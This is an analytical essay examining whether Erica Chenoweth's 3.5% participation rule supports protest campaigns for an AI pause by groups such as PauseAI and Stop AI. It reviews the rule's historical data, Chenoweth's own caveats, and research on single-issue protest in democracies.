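# Does Chenoweth's 3.5% rule support campaigns for an AI pause?

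## The 3.5% rule and its use by AI campaigners

The 3.5% rule is Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth's observation that nonviolent campaigns to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence almost always succeeded once at least 3.5% of the population took part in their largest event. Chenoweth presented the figure in a talk in 2013, and activists with different aims have since adopted it as a target, including some who want to stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence.

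These campaigners' best-known demand is an AI pause, a halt to the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. One question is whether Chenoweth's finding gives them grounds to expect a pause once enough people march. Even if it doesn't, marching for a pause could still do some good.

### What the rule covers

The Commons Library, an online collection of resources for activists, quotes Chenoweth's 2021 statement that "no revolutions have failed" after at least 3.5% of a country's people took an active part in a peak event that outsiders can observe. This wording allows no exceptions, but Chenoweth acknowledges a couple, so it is safer to say that revolutions that reach this threshold almost always succeed.

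A peak event is the single largest observed action of a campaign. For a nonviolent campaign this is usually a mass demonstration; for an armed one, Chenoweth uses the largest number of fighters. Chenoweth does not add up turnout over time. In a country of 10 million people, the threshold is 350,000 people at one event. A campaign there that holds ten marches of 50,000 reaches only 0.5%, even if each march draws entirely different people and the total is 500,000. Petition signatures and poll results do not count, although Chenoweth regards a large crowd as the visible part of much broader support.

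Chenoweth and their co-author Maria Stephan counted a campaign as a success only if it fully achieved its stated goals within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nearly all campaigns that reached 3.5% succeeded, but most of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded never reached that level.

The Commons Library attributes the influence of a crowd that size to the pressure it puts on elites. Mass participation disrupts the economy and makes coercion harder. It also shows how much sympathy the movement has and helps it win more. People inside the regime may then decide that the movement has reached critical mass and switch sides.

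All the campaigns behind the 3.5% figure were maximalist, meaning that they sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. One example is the Velvet Revolution of 1989, which ended Communist rule in Czechoslovakia. A single-issue campaign seeks to change one policy, which a government can do without giving up power. For example, Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, demanded that the UK stop licensing new oil and gas projects.

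### Where the figure came from

A precursor to the 3.5% rule appears in *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), where the political scientist Mark Lichbach conjectured that 5% of a population could topple a government, and that no opposition movement could expect to mobilise more. He thought the free-rider problem set this limit. Everyone lives under the new regime whether or not they risked anything for it, so most people leave the danger to others.

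Chenoweth and Stephan later compiled the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) dataset, which originally covered 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They used it in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), a book best known for finding that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Chenoweth then used the data to check Lichbach's 5% conjecture, found that campaigns had nearly always succeeded when at least 3.5% of the population took part, and announced the result at a TEDx event in Boulder, Colorado, in 2013.

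Campaigners soon applied the figure to causes other than revolution. In 2025 organisers of the 50501 movement, which opposes Donald Trump, made 3.5% participation their stated goal. Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement known for mass civil disobedience, had committed its British branch in 2022 to "mass mobilising towards 3.5% of the population", or about 2.4 million people. The branch later reviewed the strategy and concluded that it had not worked. It never came near that number, so its failure suggests that the threshold is hard to reach but doesn't show what a single-issue campaign would gain by reaching it.

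### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two organisations matter most here, and outsiders often mix them up.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023 to campaign for a global pause on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems of the day (PauseAI, *A new phase for PauseAI*). The pause would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists conventional methods: protests, emailing and meeting politicians, public information, and recruitment. Morgan (2026), reporting on the San Francisco protest scene for UnHerd, notes that PauseAI's code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey the law. The requirement to obey the law rules out even peaceful civil disobedience.

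PauseAI is a federation of national groups, but PauseAI US does not belong to it. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which also lobbies and organises for a treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*. It has its own leadership and approach, as PauseAI's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, stress in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). Relations have since broken down, and PauseAI formally withdrew its endorsement in a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

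Morgan reports that Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and founded Stop AI because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. Members have blocked the entrances of AI companies' offices and chained doors shut. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), Remmelt Ellen, one of the group's organisers, described the plan for a sit-in at OpenAI's gate in San Francisco that October. The participants expected the police to arrest them. They intended to return after each release until a court held them in custody, and then to argue at trial that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm.

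Stop AI also demands more than a pause. It wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI smarter and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. It wants them to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### Who has invoked the rule

Stop AI has explicitly adopted the 3.5% rule as a target. In an undated proposal whose most recent references are to late 2024, the group cites Chenoweth's research and says it plans "to hit that 3.5% population threshold" through peaceful civil disobedience and traditional protests. It would start in the United States and then turn to China and Russia. The proposal doesn't give a headcount, but 3.5% of roughly 340 million Americans is about 12 million people.

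Stop AI seems to recognize that the research concerns a different kind of campaign. It correctly describes the finding as one about overthrowing governments, then tries to make it apply by calling the US government "tyrannical because they refuse to protect us against the harms of AI". But whether a campaign is maximalist depends on what it demands, and a demand for regulation is not a demand for the government's removal, however bad the government is. By the definitions above, Stop AI is running a single-issue campaign, because it asks the existing government to shut down AI companies' work on general-purpose models, track computer hardware and set up a new federal agency. It also says it would prefer amicable relations with officials.

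The group also writes that the statistic is "only meant to show the power of peaceful protest". There is little to object to in that use, since a campaigner can draw encouragement from the Velvet Revolution without claiming to repeat it. But the next paragraph predicts, without qualification: "If we get that 3.5% population threshold we can stop AI development."

In the same document, Stop AI makes two arguments that do not depend on the 3.5% threshold. It suggests that a small group could stop the technology "very easily" by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. It also credits Just Stop Oil with ending new British oil and gas licences while mobilising far less than 1% of the population. That credit is doubtful, because the Labour Party had promised to end new licences before it won the 2024 election, and Stop AI presents no evidence that roadblocks were the reason. Still, anyone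 who accepts the example must also accept that a single-issue campaign can win without coming near 3.5%.

The proposal appears to predate a change of leadership at Stop AI in autumn 2025. Morgan reports that the group began to talk less exclusively about human extinction after that change. Members of Extinction Rebellion now mentor the group. It is unclear whether 3.5% is still its working target.

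By contrast, PauseAI's *Theory of Change* contains no turnout target. Da Rui and Fournes draw on many writings about social movements, including work by the sociologists Charles Tilly and Doug McAdam, but mention neither Chenoweth nor the rule. Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the British chapter's account of its plans, doesn't mention them either. Miller describes two routes to success. In the first, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby members of parliament as relentlessly as the sugar industry lobbies the US Congress. In the second, an AI disaster alarms the public, a million people march in Westminster, and the prime minister commits to negotiations for a global pause. A million people is about 1.4% of the British population, less than half of what the rule would require. Individual volunteers may have quoted the 3.5% figure, but there is no basis for attributing it to PauseAI as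 an organisation.

### The inference

The argument from Chenoweth's finding to an AI pause needs more steps than Stop AI's one-sentence version suggests. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Campaigns that reach 3.5% of the population at their peak event win.
2. This holds for single-issue campaigns as well as maximalist ones.
3. A pause campaign can reach 3.5% in time, before developers build the systems it wants to prevent.
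4. Winning at home would produce a pause, although a pause needs the participation of several countries.

A pause campaign that plans mass street protests has a sound plan if all four are true, but the rule doesn't support that plan if any of them is false.

Premise 1 turns Chenoweth's observation into a forecast. Premise 2 goes beyond what Chenoweth observed, because NAVCO contains no single-issue campaigns. A defender could instead argue that a crowd of 12 million would disrupt business and unsettle politicians whatever it demanded. But a regime whose opponents want it gone cannot satisfy them and survive, whereas an elected government facing a demand about AI can wait for the crowd to go home, offer a weaker law, or leave the matter to the next election.

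Premise 3 combines a number with a deadline. For scale, the nationwide No Kings protests against Trump, the sitting president, drew nearly 7 million people in October 2025, about 2% of Americans. Stop AI thinks polls make its goal look attainable, and cites a 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. Ellen, writing for the same group, was more cautious about that survey, arguing that picking an answer in a poll takes little commitment and that most Americans probably did not yet feel strongly about the matter. The campaigners set the deadline themselves. In its proposal, Stop AI warns that artificial general intelligence might arrive within a year or two.

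Both organisations accept that one country is not enough, which is why the argument needs premise 4. Stop AI proposes mobilising 3.5% of the population in other countries too, which would take some 5 million people in Russia and nearly 50 million in China. PauseAI argues that competition between companies and between states rules out a purely local pause, and it mainly hopes for a treaty that a few governments start and others join. It also describes a shortcut through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that companies use to train advanced AI, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. PauseAI reasons that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause. If so, winning in a country where one of these firms is based could matter much more than winning elsewhere, though the campaign would still have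 to persuade a government to sacrifice one of its most valuable companies.

Protests for a pause could be worthwhile even if all of these premises were false. A march of a few hundred people can bring in volunteers and press coverage, and it may persuade a legislator who already has private doubts about AI that some of her voters share them. PauseAI relies mainly on that last effect. It wants to build an organised constituency of voters whose concern about AI politicians can see and count, and this does not require 12 million people to protest.

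## Historical campaigns: what the data show and what Chenoweth warns

For each of NAVCO's 323 campaigns, Chenoweth and Stephan recorded peak participation and, among other things, whether the regime used violence and whether its security forces defected. They graded each outcome as a success, a limited success (major concessions without reaching the goal) or a failure. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, allows up to two years after the end of the campaign for a full success, but Chenoweth's later work allows only one year from the peak. By these definitions, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

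The turnout figures and the term "nonviolent" are both less precise than they seem. *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy*, a critical essay in the left-wing American magazine *Convergence*, describes many of the turnout figures, especially the older ones, as little better than guesswork. It also points out that NAVCO's category is "primarily nonviolent". Serbia's 2000 campaign counts as nonviolent because it never became an armed war, even though protesters smashed through police lines with a bulldozer and set fire to the parliament.

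### How many campaigns crossed 3.5%

Very few campaigns have mobilised close to 3.5% of the population. According to Convergence, the eleventh largest uprising in the NAVCO data was the First Intifada, the Palestinian revolt against Israeli occupation, which failed despite mobilising 3.45% of the population in 1990. If the ranking is by share of population, only ten campaigns in that version of the data exceeded 3.5%, and all ten succeeded.

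Ten wins out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. The usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate of campaigns this size extends down to about 69%. At that rate, ten campaigns would all succeed about once in 40 tries. The campaigns also weren't independent of one another. The Velvet Revolution, the Singing Revolution in the Baltic states and the fall of communism in Albania all fit the rule and took place while Soviet power was collapsing.

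The 3.5% threshold comes from the same data, and any threshold set just above the largest failure in a dataset will have a perfect record in that dataset. The largest failure here was the Intifada, which mobilised 150,000 people, or 3.45% of the population. Another 2,000 would have taken it past the threshold, but it is hard to believe that they would have ended the occupation.

Chenoweth has since found exceptions. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), a short paper first published in 2020, they report that Bahrain's 2011–2014 uprising failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. *The rule of 3.5% has been broken* (Tanner, 2021), a summary of Chenoweth's update for animal rights activists, adds Brunei in 1962, where the figure was 4%. Chenoweth explains that both countries were small monarchies with powerful foreign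 protectors, Saudi Arabia in Bahrain's case and Britain in Brunei's. A ruler who can call on foreign troops depends less on the population's cooperation. This explanation is reasonable, but Chenoweth offered it only after finding the exceptions. Brunei's revolt also falls within the period the original data covered, so the first version of NAVCO must have missed it or coded it differently.

Adding these two failures to the ten successes gives 10 out of 12, or 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 98%. This slightly understates the rule's success rate, because the newer data also contain more successes, such as Sudan's 2019 uprising. Still, the low end of the interval is about the overall success rate of nonviolent campaigns. The broader finding that larger campaigns win more often is much better supported, because it draws on hundreds of cases.

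*The “3.5% rule” needs protesting*, a column in the British magazine The New World, offers two further counterexamples. It says that two million of Hong Kong's roughly seven million residents protested, and that the peak protests in Belarus drew an estimated 10% or more of the population. The column concludes that both movements failed, but neither case is that clear. Two million was the Hong Kong organisers' figure, although the police estimate of 338,000 would also exceed 3.5%. The protests there began over a bill to allow extradition to mainland China, which the government withdrew in autumn 2019. The protesters therefore won their single-issue demand, but lost on their larger demand for democracy. In Belarus, 10% would be more than 900,000 people, whereas press estimates of the largest rallies in Minsk were nearer 200,000, or about 2%. Chenoweth's point about foreign backing plausibly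 applies to both cases, since Beijing backed the Hong Kong government and Moscow backed Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko.

### Chenoweth's warnings

Chenoweth has been more careful with the figure than many of the people who quote it, calling it a descriptive statistic about a sample of historical movements and "not necessarily a prescriptive one". It describes how past campaigns of a certain size turned out.

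A campaign also does not need 3.5% to win. In the 1990s, when about 65% of nonviolent revolutions succeeded, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak. Organisers who treat 3.5% as a requirement may therefore overestimate how many people they need, at least if they are trying to bring down a dictator.

Chenoweth also thinks momentum, organisation, strategic leadership and staying power are probably as important as turnout and often precede it. If so, a large crowd is partly a result of the things that make a campaign win, and a campaign that draws its crowd with a viral video may lack them.

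The Commons Library reports Chenoweth's most direct warning for an AI pause, which is that the finding may not apply to reform movements whose goals differ from those in NAVCO. In a 2016 radio interview quoted by Matthews, Chenoweth asked whether anti-war, anti-nuclear or social-justice campaigns have similar success rates, and answered "we don't know yet", because nobody had finished developing the methods for collecting such data. Campaigns against nuclear technology are probably the most similar to a campaign to halt AI.

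The last warning is that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people consciously try to reach the threshold. The organisers in NAVCO had never heard of the rule. They tried to win over their country, and the size of the crowd reflected how far they had succeeded. Suppose that when 3.5% of the country marched in the past, half the country sympathised. A campaign that concentrates on finding and transporting the keenest 3.5% could get the same turnout with only 10% sympathising, so turnout would no longer be a sign of the same public support. Tanner quotes Chenoweth's warning that chasing participation benchmarks "may create a loud but wildly unpopular minority".

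Online organising makes this easier, since a campaign can now gather a large crowd without the years of meetings and training that earlier movements needed. Rupert Read, then a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, made much the same point to his movement in 2019, saying that reaching 3.5% should be a side effect of successful campaigning and not its goal.

### Missing cases and a falling success rate

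The political scientist Alexei Anisin argues in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that NAVCO omits failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent ones. He also objects that it overlooks unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, which helped some revolutions succeed. When he added nineteenth-century campaigns and missing twentieth-century cases, the nonviolent success rate was 48%.

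That is not far below the original 53%, and it doesn't directly concern the largest campaigns. Researchers are more likely to overlook a small failed uprising than one that brought 4% of the population onto the streets. But Brunei shows that they can miss even a campaign of that size, and one or two omissions matter when the rule depends on about ten cases.

Chenoweth and the political scientist Christopher Wiley Shay have since corrected and extended the dataset. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) counts 628 maximalist campaigns from 1900 to 2019. Of the nonviolent campaigns that had ended, 51% succeeded, 16% had limited success and 33% failed. The success rate for violent campaigns remained 26%.

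Nonviolent revolutions have done much worse since 2010. Fewer than 34% have succeeded, and average peak participation has shrunk to 1.3% of the population. Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements themselves, which are smaller and rely too much on demonstrations when strikes and mass civil disobedience would put more pressure on a regime.

*Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that explanation. Using a different dataset, Dahl and colleagues estimated how much a mass campaign raised the chance that a non-democratic country would become a democracy, and allowed the effect to change over time. They found a clear effect from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, peaking in the late 1990s, and no detectable effect before or after. Differences between movements did not match this timing. They think the incentives of rulers and elites, and the international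 environment, are more promising explanations.

Their study includes any campaign with at least 1,000 participants, so it doesn't test the 3.5% threshold. But it suggests that the rule could describe an unusual period. The successes that fit the rule include the campaigns of the Soviet collapse, Georgia's Rose Revolution of 2003 and Lebanon's Cedar Revolution of 2005, all within the same three decades. An AI pause campaign would have to succeed after that period and against a different kind of opponent.

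### Would the same pressures work on a democracy or an AI company?

Premise 2, that the rule holds for single-issue campaigns, could be plausible even without direct evidence from NAVCO. But disruption, signs of wider support and elite defections would have to threaten an elected government or an AI company the way they threaten a dictator.

How much a protest disrupts depends on what activity it stops. A general strike closes ports and factories under any form of government, so it could put pressure on an elected government too. But if 12 million Americans march on a Saturday and return to work on Monday, they disrupt very little. An elected government can give the march a permit, while a dictator must either tolerate an open challenge or order troops to attack it, and an attack often brings out more people.

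A march puts even less pressure on an AI company. Its models run in data centres that need few staff and may be far from any protest. Protesters could reduce its revenue by cancelling subscriptions, but the effect of such a boycott would depend on how many customers left rather than how many people marched. Blockades could also interrupt the company's work, but Stop AI hopes to do this with a small group, so the 3.5% rule does not support the tactic.

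A crowd is most informative where people hide their opinions. Citizens of a dictatorship may each believe they are alone in hating the regime until they see a crowd protesting. In a democracy, polls and elections already show roughly what people think, but a march can also show how much they care. That matters a good deal to politicians, because a voter who gives up a weekend for an issue may also vote on it. In *The 3.5% fallacy*, on his blog Politics Outdoors, the sociologist David Meyer argues that large numbers of protesters can strengthen the resolve of legislators who already doubt a president's policies. The same could happen with AI, but nothing in this process suggests a sudden change at 3.5%. A legislator with a narrow majority might respond to a few hundred people in her district and ignore several million elsewhere. Protests would influence companies mainly through the politicians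 who regulate them, and perhaps through customers and recruits.

The defection of soldiers and police is the effect that fits an AI pause campaign worst. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators. *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023) cites Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 estimate that such defections make a campaign 46 times as likely to succeed. Part of that association must arise because soldiers are quicker to abandon a regime that is already falling. Even so, rulers usually lose power once their army stops obeying them.

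A government doesn't need soldiers to enforce a decision not to pause AI. The nearest equivalent to soldiers who refuse orders would be legislators from the governing party who defy their leaders and vote for a pause, and it would take enough of them to pass a law. Inside an AI company, the equivalent would be researchers who refuse to train the next model. If many of them refused together, they could slow the company down, but its rivals could carry on. A campaign could also try to persuade those researchers without mass protests.

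A large march for a pause would therefore have some of the same effects as a march against a dictator, especially as a signal to politicians. But the effects that can bring down a regime within days would be much weaker or absent. This is a reason to doubt premise 2, which is also untested.

### Extinction Rebellion and No Kings

Extinction Rebellion is the closest precedent for Stop AI's use of the rule, because it also wanted elected governments to act quickly against what it saw as a threat to humanity. It claimed on its American website that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" once 3.5% of the population joins sustained resistance. One of its videos included the line "3.5% Participation = Always Successful".

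Matthews, who was an active member of Extinction Rebellion in New Zealand, calls this a misuse of research. NAVCO's original data contain no nonviolent campaigns from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy, all countries where Extinction Rebellion was active. He also points out a contradiction in the argument of Roger Hallam, one of the movement's founders. Hallam called it "social scientifically illiterate" to say that the strategy wouldn't work, but acknowledged that no Western democracy had seen it before.

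Matthews describes several ways democracies absorb protest. A government can adopt some of a movement's demands to weaken the case for the rest. It can offer the leaders official positions, or draw activists into consultations that use up their energy. A government facing a pause campaign might create an advisory body on AI safety, or pass a law that requires companies to test their models but lets them keep building larger ones. Such a law would be at most a limited success in NAVCO's terms, though it might still be worth having.

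Matthews argues that the error harmed the movement because it led Extinction Rebellion to concentrate on mass disruption in capital cities and to dismiss lobbying and other conventional methods. He supports this by showing that leaders repeatedly cited the rule, but he doesn't show that the methods they dismissed would have achieved more, and he is careful not to endorse all of them.

In his paper, he also mentions the nearest thing to a direct test of premise 2. On 27 September 2019, an estimated 170,000 people, about 3.5% of the population, joined a climate strike in New Zealand. Greenpeace's New Zealand branch announced that this was "enough to change our world". Parliament passed a law that November with a target of net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, but the government had already introduced the bill in May. The strike may have helped the bill pass, but it did not force a reluctant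 government to reverse course, as the rule would have to predict for an AI pause.

The No Kings protests of 2025 revived the rule in the United States. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, promoted the figure of 12 million people and argued that a government would find it nearly impossible to ignore a peaceful mobilisation of 3.5% of the population. This claim is more modest than Stop AI's, because a government can pay attention to a protest and still refuse its demands.

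No Kings is more like the campaigns in NAVCO than a campaign for an AI pause is, because its target is a sitting president whom the organisers accuse of authoritarian rule. It also had advantages that AI campaigners lack, including a famous opponent and a large opposition party whose voters already disliked him. Yet even the October protests drew only about 2% of Americans, well short of 3.5%, so they aren't evidence of what would have happened above that level.

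It would be hard to know when a campaign had reached 3.5% of the population. The Harvard Kennedy School reports that Chenoweth's research team estimated turnout for the protests of 14 June 2025 at between 2 million and 4.8 million people across more than 2,150 demonstrations, or 0.6% to 1.4% of the US population. With the same relative margin of error, a crowd that might have reached 3.5% might also have been less than half that size.

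## Studies of single-issue protest in democracies

NAVCO contains no single-issue campaigns, so evidence about them has to come from other studies. Researchers have studied protests over asylum, civil rights, taxes and the environment, mostly in the United States and western Europe. Some measured opinions and others measured votes or policy, which matters because a protest can change many people's minds, and even their votes, without changing a law.

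### Social Change Lab's two reports

Social Change Lab is a non-profit that researches social movements, partly to help philanthropists decide whether to fund them. It is aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the best ways of doing good. Its 2022 report on what protest achieves draws on existing studies, opinion polls, interviews with academics and policymakers, and a case study of Extinction Rebellion.

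Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* found moderate evidence that protest affects public opinion and voting. Shifts were typically about 2–5% in natural experiments, which use a chance event such as rain on the day of a protest to separate cause from correlation. The evidence on policy was more mixed, and the effects depended heavily on political institutions and existing public opinion.

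A new campaign shouldn't expect shifts of that size, because Social Change Lab concentrated on unusually influential movements with at least 1,000 active participants. It wanted to know what protest can do rather than what it usually does. It thinks that most protest movements achieve little, but that a few may achieve enough to justify funding many.

In the group's second report, *What makes a protest movement successful?*, Ozden and Glover (2023) rated possible causes of success by their importance and the strength of the evidence. The highest rated were nonviolent tactics, large numbers and a favourable political context, which includes public opinion, allies in government and luck. One expert told the researchers that how elites receive a protest may account for 80% of the variation in outcomes, according to Commons Library's *Protest movements how effective are they*. That is one person's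 guess, but it is a useful warning against treating turnout as the main cause of success.

The evidence was weaker for three other factors: diversity among protesters, a nonviolent radical flank, and trigger events (such as the murder of George Floyd) that suddenly draw attention to a problem. Much of the case for diversity comes from interviews. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab reports in *What determines the success of movements today?* (Resilience, 2023) that three British civil servants considered diversity the second most important factor, after size, whereas most of the academics and movement experts didn't mention it.

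Social Change Lab cites the 3.5% rule to support the general claim that the number of protesters matters, and Rogers acknowledges Chenoweth's caveats. The group does not test in its reports whether anything special happens at 3.5%.

### Effects on politicians

The best evidence that politicians respond to the size of a protest comes from an experiment. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) showed each of 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers, two fictional one-minute television reports about a march for a fairer asylum system. The march drew either about 500 people, fewer than expected, or more than 5,000, more than expected. The researchers also varied whether the marchers were peaceful, agreed on a message, and planned to continue protesting.

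The larger march raised politicians' interest in the issue, their agreement with the protesters and their willingness to act, each by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A united message had a similar effect. Peaceful behaviour increased agreement by about 0.4 points but had no clear effect on willingness to act. Politicians' existing views mattered far more, with a predicted difference in agreement of about 6 points between the most and least sympathetic politicians.

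Social Change Lab overstates this result. The Resilience article says officials were "much more likely" to move towards the protesters' position when the march was large, and that this led them to act, for example by proposing a bill. But Wouters and Walgrave only asked politicians whether they would consider acting, so they measured opinions and intentions, not policy. They also could not separate the effect of a march's size from the effect of surprise, since the larger march always exceeded expectations and the smaller one always fell short.

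Size mattered less in a later experiment with 1,003 Belgian local politicians. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests* (Leuschner, 2024) found that peaceful protests prompted the most responsive reactions, while large protests mostly affected only a party's agenda.

Luca Bernardi, Daniel Bischof and Ruud Wouters studied what legislators paid attention to, using nearly 40 years of data from four Western countries. According to Resilience's summary of the study, they concluded that protest alone very rarely changes legislators' agendas, but that it has an effect when the public already sees the issue as a priority. Attention is an early stage of policymaking, and a legislature can discuss an issue at length without acting on it.

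This finding matters for an AI pause because an issue can have majority support in a poll without being a public priority, which is why Ellen was cautious about the survey that Stop AI cites. PauseAI's plan to build an organised constituency addresses that problem directly, while a turnout target addresses it only if the people who march also change how they vote or persuade others to change theirs.

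Two studies examined the effect of protest on policy. Marco Giugni and Florence Passy found that the combination of protest, favourable public opinion and political allies led to higher spending on environmental protection and lower spending on nuclear energy. Stefaan Walgrave and Rens Vliegenthart studied almost 4,000 Belgian demonstrations between 1993 and 2000 and found that larger ones had more influence on legislation, partly because they got more media coverage. The demonstrations in the sample averaged about 1,000 participants, or 0.01% of the Belgian population. Both studies are observational, so they can't fully rule out that growing public concern produced both the protests and the policies.

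### Effects on votes

Protests tend to happen where people already support the cause, which makes it hard to tell whether the protests change votes. Researchers often address this problem by using rain, which keeps some protesters at home for reasons unrelated to politics. If counties with unexpected rain on the day of a national protest later vote differently from similar counties that stayed dry, the protest is a likely cause of the difference.

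In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Wasow estimates that violence by protesters moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide the election. He used rainfall as a natural experiment to estimate the effect of violence, but not of nonviolent protest. The estimate for nonviolent protest is therefore less secure, because the counties near those protests may already have been moving towards the Democrats.

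Wasow also measured news coverage and public opinion, and these results help explain how small protests can have large effects. Nonviolent protests drew sympathetic coverage, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Civil rights leaders often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it had television stations nearby. State troopers attacked about 600 marchers there in March 1965, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that summer.

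Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios applied the rainfall method to the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. The Resilience article reports their result as an increase of 5.6% in the Democratic vote share for each additional 1% of the population that protested. A later revision of their paper gives 3.3 percentage points. Even that figure may not measure an effect of the protests. When they repeated the analysis with rainfall from nine other periods, which should have made no difference, six of the nine gave statistically significant results. Rain about a month before the protests appeared to matter almost as much as rain during them. They suggest this is because wet weather in one month tends to go with wet weather in the next. That explanation could be right, but the study is weak evidence until someone confirms it.

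### A critical review of the evidence

A critical review from 2025 tested Social Change Lab's claims more strictly by considering only natural experiments with real-world outcomes. The reviewer had donated to PauseAI US and disclosed that they would prefer to find that protests work, but still excluded the Black Lives Matter study from the main analysis because of the failed checks.

The three remaining studies of nonviolent protest covered the Tea Party rallies of 2009, the Women's March of 2017 and the first Earth Day in 1970. The Tea Party was a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Rain on the day of its rallies reduced later Republican votes by a number equal to about 1% of the population but did not increase Democratic votes, which suggests that the rallies got supporters to vote rather than converting opponents. Rain on 627 other dates almost never had as large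 an apparent effect. The Women's March study found that the protests increased the vote share of female candidates, but it used a more complicated mix of weather measures because rain alone did not predict attendance.

Pooling the three studies gave an average effect of about 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.5. The Earth Day figure in this average measures environmental attitudes, not votes. To see how much publication bias might matter, the reviewer added an imaginary study that found no effect for each real one. This halved the estimate to 0.8 points and left it barely statistically significant.

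The reviewer mainly criticized Social Change Lab for being too ready to treat correlation as causation. For example, it had written that Wasow's comparison of similar counties could "mimic an experiment", and had accepted the Black Lives Matter result as causal. It had also relied on a study of 30 European countries that found a relationship between protest and votes in western Europe but not across the whole sample. If researchers check enough subgroups, one will probably show an effect by chance.

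The reviewer nevertheless concluded that the group's main claims about opinion and voting were well supported, and was 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. This confidence does not apply to effects on policy, which none of the natural experiments directly tested. All of the experiments also involved large, nationwide American protests whose aims already had considerable support. A demand to halt AI development may be further from what most voters and politicians consider reasonable than those aims were.

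James Ozden of Social Change Lab had already answered similar criticism in the discussion under *Protest movements how effective are they*. A reader objected that the group rated evidence by counting supportive studies, with seven or more earning a rating of "strong". Ozden replied that the researchers had looked for studies on both sides and found five sound studies of voting, all of which showed positive effects in at least some contexts. He thought this was extremely unlikely to happen by chance. But his calculation assumed that all studies are equally likely to be published, and journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect.

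The same reader complained that the group had chosen influential movements and then measured their influence. Ozden answered that it had not excluded any study for finding no effect, and that academics rarely study small protests. This clears the group of cherry-picking, but it means that we can learn little about small protests from the evidence. One expert quoted by Commons Library pointed to studies of small anti-austerity protests in Greece, Spain and Portugal that seemed to find almost no effect. Ozden expected the report to change readers' views only slightly or moderately.

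### Why a larger effect does not imply a threshold

Even if larger protests have more influence, 3.5% need not be a turning point. If there were a threshold, adding protesters would make little difference until the crowd reached a certain size, and then a great deal. Wouters and Walgrave tested only two sizes, so they could not have detected such a jump. Their larger march would have been about 0.05% of Belgium's population, yet politicians responded to it.

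The voting studies don't show a jump either, though most estimate a single average effect per protester, which would hide any threshold. The 2025 review calculated from the Tea Party and Women's March studies that each additional 1% of the population protesting raised the relevant vote share by about 12 percentage points. At that rate, a protest by 3.5% of the population would add 42 points, enough to turn almost any defeat into a landslide. Either the estimate is too high, or each additional protester matters less as the crowd grows. In the second case, the first few hundred thousand protesters would have more effect than the last few hundred thousand before 3.5%.

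The thresholds in democracies concern votes. An extra percentage point of the vote may put a party in power or change nothing, depending on how close the election is. Richard Nixon won the popular vote in 1968 by less than one point, so the shift Wasow estimates could have been decisive. The protest turnout needed to change a result therefore varies from one election or legislative vote to the next.

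The first Earth Day, in April 1970, is the best case for applying the 3.5% rule to a single issue. Organisers estimated that 20 million people took part, about 10% of Americans. The US government created the Environmental Protection Agency that December, and Congress passed a much stronger Clean Air Act. Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy found that places where it rained on Earth Day had weaker support for environmental protection years later and more birth defects, which pollution can cause.

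However, many participants were students attending events at their schools and universities, and environmental protection already had support in both parties. Nixon had signed a major environmental law almost four months earlier. Hungerman and Moorthy compared places where it rained with places where it didn't, so their results suggest that local events mattered but can't show that national turnout passed a threshold. A pause campaign would probably face much more resistance from industry and the government.

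### Radical flanks

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more confrontational tactics than the rest. It might make moderate groups look reasonable or discredit the whole cause. Social Change Lab thinks a violent flank usually does harm and a nonviolent one is more likely to help.

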